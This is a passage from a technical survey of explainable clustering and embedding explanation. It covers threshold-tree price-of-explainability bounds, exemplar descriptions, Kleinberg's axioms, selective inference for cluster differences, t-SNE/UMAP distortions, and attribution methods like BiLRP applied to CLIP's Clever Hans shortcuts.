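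The loss increases more for k-means because it squares distances. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two steps through 1 have squared distances of only 1 each, so moving a point from one centre to the next can increase the loss far more than the separate distances suggest. On some datasets, any single cut multiplies the loss by a factor of order k. Gupta and colleagues showed that the levels of the tree cannot add a full further factor of ln k on top of this, because cuts that increase the loss so much also break the problem into much smaller parts. The upper and lower bounds now differ by a factor of ln ln k, which is below 2 for up to 1,600 clusters. Gupta and colleagues conjecture that the true increase is a factor of order k.

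The price of explainability also depends on the number of features, d. Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, proved a bound of O(d log k) for k-medians. For k-means, Charikar and Hu (2021), in *Near-Optimal Explainable k-Means for All Dimensions*, found that the price grows like k^(1−2/d), ignoring powers of log k. With two features the exponent is zero, so only the logarithmic factors remain. With four features the price grows roughly like the square root of k, and with twenty it grows almost as fast as k.

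In November 2025, *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) still listed the 2023 results as the best known. The main addition since then came from Algorithmist, a team of AI agents that propose algorithms, write proofs and review each other's work (Kulkarni, 2026, *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*). Asked for explainable clustering under extra constraints, it proved that a deterministic method can reach the 1 + H(k−1) guarantee, in polynomial time if either k or the number of features is fixed. The method finds the optimal tree by solving the problem for small groups of points and combining the answers. The optimal tree is no worse than the average random one, so it has the same guarantee. Charikar and Hu had already noted in 2021 that such a procedure finds the optimal k-means tree. Its running time is n to a power that grows with the number of features, so it is practical only when there are few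 features.

Algorithmist also dealt with privacy. If a method chooses the centres so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person, and then builds the tree from the centres alone, the tree reveals nothing further. Its third result is a price of explainability of O(k^(p−1) log log k) for objectives that sum p-th powers of distances, with p above 2. Gupta and colleagues had announced an extension of this kind without giving details. None of these results closes the gap for k-means.

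### Long rules and real data

A tree whose clusters fit the data well can still be hard to read. Deng, Gavva and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibility of Depth Reduction in Explainable Clustering*, cite a survey of 69 people in which the length of the path to a leaf affected readability most, but that path can't always be short. Suppose the clusters are the single points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). Any cut can separate only one of them from the rest, so the tree needs a depth of three, although a balanced tree with four leaves has a depth of two. For k such points, Dasgupta and colleagues showed that the depth must be k − 1. Deng and colleagues proved that this can happen with just two features, using clusters that block one another so that a correct tree has to separate them one at a time. A tree even one level shorter can have a clustering error larger than the best tree's by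 an arbitrarily large factor.

In later work, Makarychev and Shan reduced the factor by which the rules increase the k-means error to roughly log² k by allowing slightly more than k leaves. A clustering with 100 clusters might get 110 leaves, for example, which gives the reader more rules to remember.

These bounds cover every possible dataset, including ones without groups. Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models*, instead assume that each cluster is a random cloud around a centre. They show that the k-medians price of explainability exceeds 1 by at most the average distance between a point's true centre and the one the tree gives it, divided by the average spread of the clouds. The price is therefore close to 1 if the tree rarely sends a point to the wrong centre.

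Argov and Wagner used the adjusted Rand index (1 for identical groupings, about 0 for chance agreement) to measure how closely trees match the clusterings they are meant to describe. For k-means clusterings, the best tree scored 1.00 on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and 0.78 on measurements of dry beans. On image and text embeddings with 512 or 768 dimensions, the best scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. Ordinary decision trees did well on the small datasets but scored 0.04 or less on several of the large ones. The failure that Dasgupta and colleagues constructed may therefore well occur in practice.

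### Describing clusters by examples

A rule about entry 217 of an embedding would be useless even if it were accurate. *Explainable Clustering via Exemplars* (Davidson, Livanos and colleagues, 2022) instead describes each cluster by some of its members, called exemplars. A set of exemplars explains a cluster if every member lies within a chosen distance ε of at least one of them. For a cluster of photographs of Jacques Chirac, the exemplars might show him as a prime minister in his forties and as a president after sixty, since he looked very different at those ages.

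The length of the description depends on ε. With ε = 3, the point (2,2) covers the whole first cluster of the six-point example, because the other points in that cluster are 2.83 away. With ε = 2.5, no point covers any other, so all six become exemplars.

Finding the shortest description is hard even for one cluster with two features. Davidson and colleagues prove this by translating another problem into it. Given a set of equal disks on a plane, the task is to choose as few as possible so that every other disk touches or overlaps a chosen one. This problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. If the centre of each disk is a data point and ε is twice the radius, two disks touch or overlap exactly when their centres are within ε of each other. The smallest set of exemplars then gives the smallest set of disks, so a fast method for finding exemplars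 would also solve the disk problem.

An approximate answer is easier to get. A greedy method repeatedly chooses the point that covers the most uncovered members, and needs at most about log n times the minimum number of exemplars. If the user limits the number of exemplars, the method covers at least 63% as many points as the best choice could. Trees are similarly hard to optimize. Gupta and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always get within a factor of about ½ ln k of the optimal tree.

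Exemplars do not show where a cluster ends. With ε = 4.5, the point (2,2) also covers (5,5), which the definition allows even though (5,5) belongs to the other cluster. A tree, by contrast, assigns every new point to exactly one cluster.

### Explaining a clustering or replacing it

Argov and Wagner point out that a threshold tree approximates the given clustering with a different model. One can therefore object that the tree replaces the clustering rather than explaining it. In the six-point example, the rule "x is at most 3.5" describes the k-means clustering incorrectly for two of the six points. For instance, it puts (3,7) in the first cluster, whereas k-means put it in the second.

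The price of explainability does not measure this error. *Explainable Evidential Clustering* (2025) instead judges a tree by its accuracy, the share of points that it assigns as the original clustering did. The two measures can rank the same rules differently:

| Rule for the first cluster | Points that keep their cluster | Cost relative to k-means |
|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 3.5 | 4 of 6 | 1.08 |
| x ≤ 2.5 | 5 of 6 | 1.23 |
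| x + y ≤ 7 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

The rule in the last row uses a slanted cut, which threshold trees don't allow. Argov and Wagner note that trees with such cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but arguably explain less. Whether they explain less depends on the features. If x and y are spending on food and on clothes, their sum is easy to understand, but a weighted sum of age, income and postcode isn't.

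A defender of threshold trees can reply that the user is free to adopt the tree's clusters, and the rules are then exactly true because they define the groups. Laber and Murtinho take roughly this position when they call the approach "middle-of-the-road", because it uses the output of a possibly opaque method to build a model that people can read in full. This is a good reply if nobody has acted on the original clustering yet. A supermarket planning its first customer segments loses little by choosing the tree, and it can use the cost ratio to see how much compactness it gives up.

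Replacing the original clustering with the tree's is a poor solution when the original has already affected people. If the bank set its loan terms by the k-means groups, a customer at (3,7) got the second group's terms, and a tree that puts her in the first group cannot explain them. The bank could still use the tree as a summary if it reports the tree's accuracy and identifies the customers for whom the rules are wrong. Choosing exemplars after the clustering avoids the problem because this leaves every assignment unchanged. However, the main algorithms of Davidson and colleagues construct the clusters and exemplars together, so using them also means adopting a new clustering.

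## Whether the clusters are in the data or made by the method

K-means returns ten clusters when the number of clusters is set to ten, even if the data contains no groups. The bank could then explain every assignment and summarize the groups in short rules, and these explanations could describe the clustering faithfully even if the groups existed only because someone ran the algorithm. Whether the groups exist in the data is therefore a separate explanation target. In supervised learning, the labels answer the corresponding question, because customers who repaid and customers who defaulted were different before anyone trained a classifier to tell them apart. Clustering has no such labels, so its groups can't be checked in the same way.

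### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

One might hope to define clusters by listing what every good method must do. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proved that three plausible requirements contradict each other. His methods see only the distances between points and divide the points into groups. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, state the conditions as follows:

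- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number leaves the clusters unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether the user measures in metres or feet.
- Richness: for every possible division of the points, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- Consistency: the clusters stay the same if points in the same cluster move closer together and points in different clusters move further apart.

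A small example shows the conflict. Richness requires the method to put four points into four separate clusters for some set of distances, and into two pairs for another. Suppose it separates points at 0, 3, 6 and 9, and pairs up points at 1, 2, 9 and 10. Multiplying the second set by ten gives 10, 20, 90 and 100, and scale invariance requires the same two pairs. But every distance is now larger than the corresponding one in the first set, where each point had its own cluster, so consistency requires four clusters. Other starting distances lead to the same contradiction, because scaling can make every distance as large as necessary.

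Any two of the conditions can hold together. One method links all points closer than some threshold and treats linked points as a cluster. With a threshold of one metre, it violates only scale invariance. With a threshold of a tenth of the largest distance between points, it violates only consistency, since moving one cluster far away raises the threshold and may merge two others. If the method links the closest points until k clusters remain, it violates only richness. K-means with a fixed k also violates richness, and Kleinberg showed that it can violate consistency too.

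Many of the replies weaken consistency, with good reason. Suppose a method puts all the points in one cluster, and the points then move closer together, but much more so within the left half and within the right half than between them. The points now form two tight groups, but a consistent method must still return one cluster. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) adds that scale invariance and consistency are too strong even without richness, because a method that satisfies both and ever returns a single all-inclusive cluster can never return anything else.

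A weaker condition, refinement-consistency, allows the old clusters to split. *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that some methods satisfy it together with scale invariance and near-richness, which requires every division to be possible except the one into single points. *Possibility results for graph clustering* (2018) finds that Kleinberg's conflict also arises when the points form a network, and avoids it by replacing the consistency condition.

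Kuroda and colleagues instead change the output to a hierarchy of nested clusters, which can keep the original cluster and add the two halves inside it. They prove that infinitely many hierarchical methods satisfy close analogues of all three conditions. One is a version of single linkage, which merges the two clusters with the closest pair of points. The corresponding versions of average and Ward linkage, two other popular merging rules, do not qualify. Any finite collection of qualifying methods also agrees on clusters that are far enough apart. Kleinberg's theorem therefore shows that a clustering method has to assume a definition of a cluster, not that groups are never in the data. The choice of definition matters most where the groups are poorly separated.

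### What would make a cluster true

On the realist view, some groupings exist in nature whether or not anyone looks for them, and a clustering is right if it recovers them. Philosophers call these groupings natural kinds, and the usual candidates are chemical elements and biological species. *What are the true clusters?* (Hennig, 2015) argues that even researchers who want to discover real groups must decide which ones count, because the same objects usually fall into real categories in several ways. A real category also need not form a cluster. For example, men and women may answer an attitude survey in the same way.

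Hennig contrasts realist aims with constructive ones, where somebody divides the data for a practical purpose, such as market segmentation. The aim determines the method. K-means heavily penalises large distances within a cluster, so he considers it unsuitable for delimiting species, which may be spread over very different areas. *An empirical comparison and characterisation of nine popular clustering methods* (2021) argues that several clusterings of one benchmark dataset can each qualify as true, and that a clustering which departs from the known classes may be more interesting to science than one that matches them.

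Ulrike von Luxburg, Robert Williamson and Isabelle Guyon argued in 2012 that clusterings should be judged by their use. The bank can judge its groups this way by testing whether loan terms based on them work better than terms based on other groups. But usefulness doesn't show that the groups exist. Clothing sizes are useful even though body measurements vary continuously. A biologist who asks whether a tissue contains two types of cell needs a different kind of evidence, preferably from outside the clustered data. If someone has clustered animals by appearance, for example, observing which ones interbreed could show that the clusters are not species.

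Hennig's position seems the strongest of these because it can accommodate the others. The realist and the user of market segments are asking different questions. Hennig rejects the word "natural" when it is used to claim special authority for one classification, but he accepts that reality resists some classifications more than others, so his view does not make all clusterings equally good.

### How a test can invent a difference

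Analysts often explain clusters by listing the features on which they differ significantly. To see what can go wrong, draw 100 values from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and cut them at their mean, which is approximately what k-means with two clusters does. The upper half averages about 0.8 above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below it, a difference of 1.6. The cut also reduces the standard deviation within each half to about 0.6. The usual t statistic, the difference divided by its standard error, is therefore

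t ≈ 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13.

A t value beyond 2 normally counts as significant. More data makes the problem worse, since t grows with the square root of the sample size and reaches about 26 with 400 data points. The difference of 1.6 between the halves is real, but splitting the data produced it, and the test assumes that someone chose the groups before seeing the data.

A test at the 5% level should find a difference in only 5% of cases where none exists. In simulations from *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (Chen and Gao, 2026), the ordinary test found a difference in 85% to 100% of such cases. The mistake is built into common software, including a function in Seurat, a widely used package for analysing single cells (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020, *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*).

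### Taking the clustering into account

Gao and colleagues repair the test by changing its question. They ask how often so large a difference would arise among datasets in which the algorithm returns these same two clusters. This is selective inference, meaning inference that allows for how the analyst selected the hypothesis. The calculation slides the two clusters towards and away from each other, leaves everything else unchanged, and records the set S of distances at which the algorithm still finds them. If d is the observed distance between the cluster means, and D is the distance that chance alone would produce between two fixed groups, the p-value is

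p = P(D ≥ d and D in S) / P(D in S).

In the example, the standard error for two fixed groups of 50 is 0.2, so a difference of 1.6 is 8 standard errors. (The t statistic was 13 because it used the reduced spread within the halves.) Suppose the value closest to the cut is 0.01 away from it. Pushing each half inwards by more than 0.01 moves that value across the cut and changes the clusters, so S contains only differences of at least 1.58, or 7.9 standard errors. The p-value is the chance of exceeding 8 standard errors divided by the chance of exceeding 7.9, which is 0.45, so the difference is not unusual for clusters made this way. If the closest value had been 0.5 away, S would have started at 3 standard errors and p would have been below one in a trillion. In this example, the result depends on the size of the empty gap at the cut.

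*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) extended the approach to k-means. Both tests require the covariance of the features, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. When real clusters exist, an estimate from the whole dataset is too large because it includes the distances between them. The test then misses real differences. Chen and Gao avoid this estimate by redrawing the points of the two clusters around their common mean, with the same sample covariance, and keeping the redraws from which the algorithm recovers the same clusters.

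They tried this on gene activity in 72 leukaemia samples, which k-means had divided into three clusters. Cluster 1 was 96% acute myeloid leukaemia. Clusters 2 and 3 were mostly B-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, at 67% and 85%. These are the p-values:

| Clusters compared | Ordinary test | Chen and Witten, estimated covariance | Chen and Gao |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.941 | 0.005 |
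| 1 and 3 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.201 | 0.015 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.966 | 0.316 |

Only the new test distinguishes the two diseases without also distinguishing the two clusters dominated by the same disease. The method assumes normally distributed data, and with heavier-tailed data it produced too many false positives after hierarchical clustering, though not after k-means. For hierarchical clustering, *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds a little randomness to the merging, which gives a valid p-value at every merge and detects more real differences than earlier selective tests.

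Selective inference also works for clusters found inside a neural network, if the network was trained on other data. In *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026) tested 100 genes in tumour samples from children with neuroblastoma. When they split low-risk patients into four clusters, ordinary tests found between 10 and 37 differing genes per pair of clusters, while selective inference found between 0 and 6. When they included high-risk patients and used only two clusters, both methods found 47. The correction evidently doesn't just suppress every result, although nobody knows which of these genes truly differ.

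A significant difference between two clusters still doesn't establish that they are separate groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that a valid comparison of two selected clusters doesn't automatically support a conclusion about underlying biological groups. For instance, if cells mature gradually, an algorithm may split the sequence in the middle, and the two parts will have truly different averages even though they aren't two types of cell.

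### Why splitting the data is difficult

Gao and colleagues show that testing on held-out data, the standard protection against using data twice in supervised learning, also fails badly for clusters. Suppose the analyst clusters half of the points, assigns the other half to those clusters, and tests for differences there. In the normal example, the first half of the data would put the cut near zero. Applying that cut to the other 50 values again separates high values from low ones, and t is still about 9. The test fails because a held-out point gets its cluster from the same values that the analyst is about to test, whereas a held-out customer in a loan dataset already has a repayment record.

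Data fission and data thinning split each value instead of the dataset. For a normally distributed value X, the analyst draws random noise W and forms two copies, X + W and X − W. The analyst then clusters the points using the first copies and runs the test on the second. The covariance between the copies is Var(X) − Var(W), so if the variance of W exactly equals that of X, the copies are independent and the test is valid.

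That variance is hard to know. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for how often a test finds a false difference when the noise variance is wrong. By that formula, if the noise variance is 20% too low, a test at the 5% level finds a false difference about 14% of the time with 100 values and about 80% of the time with 1,000. If the data contains real clusters, the noise must match the variance within each cluster, which the analyst cannot calculate without already knowing the clusters.

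Thinning each feature separately can also produce false positives when the features are correlated. Hivert and colleagues did this with 500 genes in 454 white blood cells of one kind, all from one donor, where they expected no clusters. The false-positive rate was 100%. It fell to 5% when they clustered on one gene at a time, because the first copy of one gene could then no longer reveal anything about the second copy of another. In Chen and Gao's simulations with normal data, thinning that used the covariance of all the features together rejected only about 2% of true null hypotheses. *Testing hypotheses via orthogonalization* (2026) extends splitting to counts with many zeros, typical of single-cell data, and its false-positive rate stayed within the limit in simulations. Whether splitting is safe therefore depends on how well the assumed distribution fits the data, which the clusters themselves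 make hard to check.

### Stability under resampling

Another check is to repeat the clustering on slightly different data, on the theory that real groups should keep turning up. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) describes the usual procedure. The analyst draws many random subsamples, clusters each into k groups, and measures what share of points the clusterings place differently after matching their labels. The analyst then chooses the k with the least disagreement. Disagreement tends to rise with k even in data without clusters, so some versions divide it by the disagreement in reference data that has no structure.

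The sample of normal values passes the basic check easily. Two samples of 100 have means about 0.11 apart on average, so only about 4.5% of the distribution lies between the two cuts. With samples of 10,000, that share falls to 0.45%. The split is extremely stable even though the data has no clusters. A comparison with reference data from a normal distribution would reveal the problem, because the split would be just as stable there, but a comparison with other reference data might not.

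A theorem in von Luxburg's overview explains the failure. It concerns an idealised k-means that always finds the clustering with the lowest objective value. As the samples grow, the disagreement between clusterings of different samples vanishes if one clustering has the lowest value, and persists if several tie. Ties come from symmetry and have little to do with the correct number of clusters. For example, if three tight groups of equal size lie at 0, 5 and 10 and k-means looks for two clusters, the middle group can join either neighbour, so the result is unstable. If the middle group lies at 3 instead, it always joins the group at 0, so the two-cluster result is stable even though there are three groups.

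In practice, k-means starts from random centroids and can get stuck in a local optimum, so its results can differ between runs. With two well-separated, normally distributed groups, k = 3 and suitably chosen starting centroids, it splits the first group in about half of the runs and the second in the other half. Checking stability can therefore show that k is too large, but often not that it is too small. Unstable clusters deserve little trust, and even stable ones may only result from the method making the same cut every time.

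### Two-dimensional maps

Many researchers find clusters by eye, using t-SNE or UMAP. These methods draw data with many features as a two-dimensional map and are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. Islands on the map look like groups, and biologists often label them as cell types. As with other clusters, the islands may come from the data or from the method that drew the map.

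Some distortion is unavoidable, because four points can all be the same distance apart in three dimensions but not on a flat map. t-SNE also discards information before drawing the map. For each point, it turns the squared distances d² to the other points into weights proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), where s is a width set for that point, and rescales the weights to add up to one. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. A point with neighbours at distances 1 and 3 therefore gets the same weights as one with neighbours at 31.64 and 31.76. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) uses this to build impostor datasets whose points are all almost equally far apart, but which give the same t-SNE map as real data. UMAP also produced much the same map for a single-cell dataset and its impostor. Adding a single harmful point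 could destroy the clusters on a t-SNE map, even for very large datasets, but affected UMAP's map less.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two distorts the data so much that the maps do more harm than good in exploratory biology. According to figures cited in *Optimal transport analysis of high-dimensional flow cytometry data in immuno-oncology*, UMAP loses most nearest neighbours, the positions of cell types correlate at most 0.4 with the original space, and ratios of distances grow by a factor of 4 to 200.

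Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used inadequate measures. They concede that the maps don't preserve distances, but find that they keep useful information about neighbourhoods and classes. Both sides can be right about much of this, because a map that replaces a cell's 15 nearest neighbours with 15 other cells of the same type loses every neighbour but keeps the type. Such a map is a reasonable guide to which cells belong together, but a poor one to how far apart two groups are in the data or whether there is a gap between them.

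A map can show gaps that are not in the data. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), a UMAP map drawn with default settings splits one class of fibre tracts into two pieces, with another class between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025) describes a similar problem with the internal activations of a network that decodes radio signals. Clustering after UMAP gave 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning, while clustering without it gave 139 that were easier to interpret.

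*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* presents a tool that shows where a map is distorted. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) clusters the original data first and draws the map afterwards, reversing the usual order. This makes the clusters easier to test, though some may still be false. Selective inference has to rerun the procedure that chose the groups, which is possible with an algorithm but hardly possible when an analyst circled a group on the map by eye.

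## Explaining an embedding that has no label

Clusterings and two-dimensional maps of images or texts are usually computed from embeddings, so they depend on whatever features the embeddings encode. For example, a hospital's X-rays may fall into two stable, well-separated groups that differ only in the marks two scanners print in the corner. Finding this out requires explaining the embedding itself. Attribution divides a number among the input features, but an embedding's coordinates have no names, so someone must first choose which number to explain, depending on what they want to know about the embedding.

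### What keeps an embedding where it is

Crabbé and van der Schaar choose the inner product of the embedding with itself. One copy stays fixed at f(x), and the attribution method varies only the input x̃ of the other:

g(x̃) = f(x) · f(x̃).

Take a linear model that turns two features into the embedding (x₁, x₁ + x₂), so that its matrix has the rows (1,0) and (1,1). The input x = (1,2) has the embedding (1,3). With that copy fixed,

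g(x̃) = 1 × x̃₁ + 3 × (x̃₁ + x̃₂) = 4x̃₁ + 3x̃₂.

At x, this equals 10. Relative to a baseline input of zeros, feature 1 contributes 4 and feature 2 contributes 6. Rotating the embedding space would change both coordinates but not these contributions.

Holding one copy of the embedding fixed makes g sensitive to changes in direction. If both copies varied, g would be the embedding's squared length, which stays at 9 when the embedding moves from (3,0) to (0,3). The inner product with the fixed copy falls from 9 to 0. Fixing one copy also makes g a weighted sum of the coordinates, so a method such as Shapley values needs to run only once, not once per coordinate.

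To check the results, Crabbé and van der Schaar masked the features with the highest scores and measured how far the embedding moved in encoders of handwritten digits, heartbeats and small photographs. Masking these features moved the embedding much further than masking random ones.

They also rank training examples. One approach estimates, without retraining, how the model's loss on the new input would change if a training example had been missing. For an autoencoder, which compresses an input and rebuilds it, they count only the effect that runs through the compressing half, because users normally discard the other half. This approach does not obviously extend to contrastive training, where the loss depends on pairs of inputs. A simpler approach uses only the embeddings and writes the new one as a mixture of training embeddings. If the new embedding is (2,1) and the training embeddings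 are (1,1) and (5,1), the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) similarly estimates how strongly selected training examples shaped the embedding space of a self-supervised model and traces each new embedding back to the most influential ones.

The explanations these tools give depend heavily on the encoder's training task. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained encoders on the same digits to rebuild an image, remove noise from it, fill in a missing part, or classify it. The pixel scores of any two encoders correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44, and their scores for training examples at only 0.06 to 0.12. An explanation of one encoder's embedding therefore reveals little about another encoder's embedding of the same image.

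t-SNE maps pose an extra difficulty, because t-SNE places a fixed set of points and supplies no function to attribute. *MEDALLION* (2026) trains a neural network to reproduce the positions on such a map, with the squared distance as its loss, and attributes the network's output to the original features. This network is a surrogate, like a classifier fitted to cluster labels. If t-SNE has drawn a gap that the data does not contain, the attribution will still name the features "responsible" for it.

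### Similarity to chosen examples

An attribution of g can show which pixels keep a photograph of a dog where it is in the embedding space, but not why the photograph lies close to photographs of cats. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a set of examples to compare with, the corpus, and a contrasting set, the foil. The number to explain is

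(average of s(x, c) over the corpus) − (average of s(x, v) over the foil),

where s is the cosine similarity, the inner product of two embeddings divided by both their lengths. Suppose the corpus is one cat with the embedding (1,0), the foil is one dog with (0,1), and the photograph in question has (0.6, 0.8). The score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If blurring one patch turns the embedding to (0.8, 0.6), the score rises to 0.2, so that patch had made the photograph less like the cat, relative to the dog, by 0.4.

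Lin and colleagues tested this on a network that sorts bone X-rays into normal and abnormal. They started from a blurred X-ray, restored its pixels in order of importance, and recorded the average probability that a classifier gave to the corpus class along the way. For X-rays that did not belong to that class, their ranking scored 0.590, a random order 0.406, and a ranking by similarity to the X-ray's own embedding 0.330. The similarity ranking finds the pixels that keep the embedding where it is, and restoring those first should delay a move towards another class, so its low score does not make it a bad ranking. Their method also scored best when they measured contrastive similarity, but they concede that this is unsurprising because contrastive similarity is what the method explains.

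The corpus can be text if the model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. When the corpus was "This is a photo of a mountain" and the foil was the same sentence about clouds, the method highlighted the mountain in an image of a landscape. When the two sentences were swapped, it highlighted the clouds. An attribution without a corpus highlighted both.

The foil can be hard to choose. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) explains embeddings of geographical locations with a technique that, for language models, uses an empty string as the neutral comparison. There is no empty location, so the study uses the north pole, because training datasets contain few or no images from there. A different neutral point might give different explanations. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that, whatever the foil, the method cannot explain similarity to a corpus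 about which the model has learned nothing.

### Pairs of features

Choosing a corpus requires some idea of what to look for, which someone who suspects an unknown artefact doesn't have. The alternative is to take two inputs that the model represents as similar and identify which features of one match which features of the other. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called BiLRP, which divides the inner product of two embeddings among pairs of features, one from each input.

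For a linear model with matrix W, multiplying out the inner product is enough:

Wx · Wx′ = Σᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xᵢ x′ⱼ,

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W. In the model above, the columns are (1,1) and (0,1). Let x = (1,2) and x′ = (2,1), with the embeddings (1,3) and (2,3). Their similarity is 2 + 9 = 11, and it splits as follows:

| | Feature 1 of x′ | Feature 2 of x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 of x | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
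| Feature 2 of x | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |

More of feature 2's share in x comes from feature 1 of x′ than from feature 2 of x′. The row sums alone, 5 and 6, would not show this. If x is compared with itself, the row sums are 4 and 6, the same contributions that Crabbé and van der Schaar's method gives.

A deep network has no single matrix W, so BiLRP runs relevance propagation separately for each coordinate of the embedding and each input. For each coordinate, it multiplies each feature's result for one input by each feature's result for the other, then adds up the products for each pair of features across coordinates. In the example, the first coordinate, x₁, gives (1,0) for x and (2,0) for x′, whose only non-zero product is 2, for the pair of first features. The second coordinate, x₁ + x₂, gives (1,2) and (2,1), with the products 2, 1, 4 and 2. Adding the products for each pair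 gives 4, 1, 4 and 2 again. The shares add up exactly to the similarity if the network uses rectified linear units and has no constant terms. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, so users look at links between patches instead.

The correct explanation for why two inputs are similar is rarely known, so Eberle and colleagues built a case where it is. They trained a network to count the matching positions in two sequences of six digits, which it learned to do almost perfectly. The correct explanation is the set of matches, and BiLRP recovered them better than three simpler methods. The test is fair for this task, but photographs are much more complex than six-digit sequences.

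BiLRP revealed unexpected matches in photographs. Part of the similarity that a standard image network computed between video frames came from a stationary corner flag, although the network appeared to be recognising the moving footballer in front of it. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that others have since applied BiLRP to text.

Scoring pairs of features is especially useful when an image contains several objects. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain the similarity between an image and a caption. They hide random image patches and words, record the similarity each time, and fit a sum with one term for every patch, every word and every pair. As a test, they joined pictures of different objects into one image and checked whether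 each word was linked to its own object. A random explanation scores 0.25. A leading method that scores features singly reached 0.68 with one object but only 0.28 with four, while their method scored 0.83 and 0.85. In another image, the strongest link ran from the word "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar". *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) obtains pair scores from existing single-feature methods and also recovers links that those methods miss.

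### X-rays matched by their annotations

A link like that may be an isolated case, or it may reflect how the model generally works. The 2024 chest X-ray study described earlier, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), traces such flaws from the embedding to the systems built on it.

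That study examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. BiLRP traced the similarity between pairs of X-rays to their written annotations, not the lungs. PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where the researchers work.

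The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to detect COVID-19. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative images, was 88.6%. The test set had 45 negative images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hospital dataset and 25 from a mixed collection on GitHub. The classifier wrongly flagged none of the NIH images but 40% of the GitHub ones, or about ten images, for an overall false-positive rate of 14%. On the GitHub images, balanced accuracy fell to 75.2%.

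All 70 positive test images also came from GitHub. Labelling every GitHub image positive, regardless of the lungs, would correctly classify all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives. That is a balanced accuracy of 82%, not far below the classifier's 88.6%.

This makes the failure easy to believe, but it weakens the case against unsupervised learning in particular. The training data had the same imbalance, with 2,552 of its 2,720 negative images from the NIH and every positive one from GitHub, so learning the source would have helped almost any classifier separate the two classes. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites an experiment in which some COVID-19 classifiers, first trained on the general image collection ImageNet, performed just as well with the lungs hidden. BiLRP also shows that the annotations already dominated the similarities before anyone trained a classifier to detect the disease.

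### Trucks and fish

For a more controlled test, Kauffmann and colleagues used ImageNet images of eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two methods that train a network to give altered versions of the same image similar embeddings, and with a network trained on labels. They again put a linear classifier on top of each.

Many of the garbage trucks had a text logo in the lower left corner of the picture. BiLRP showed that CLIP's similarities relied on it, and the researchers checked this by pasting a similar logo into all 400 test images. In the fish pictures, people often hold up their catch. CLIP responded to the face, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins to the body. The table gives the accuracy in per cent:

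| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo added | Fish | Fish with a person | Fish without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing because BiLRP had highlighted the logo, and adding the logo had the effect one would predict. Nothing else was changed, and only CLIP lost much accuracy. Other kinds of truck misclassified as garbage trucks now made up 55% of its errors, compared with less than 15% for the other models.

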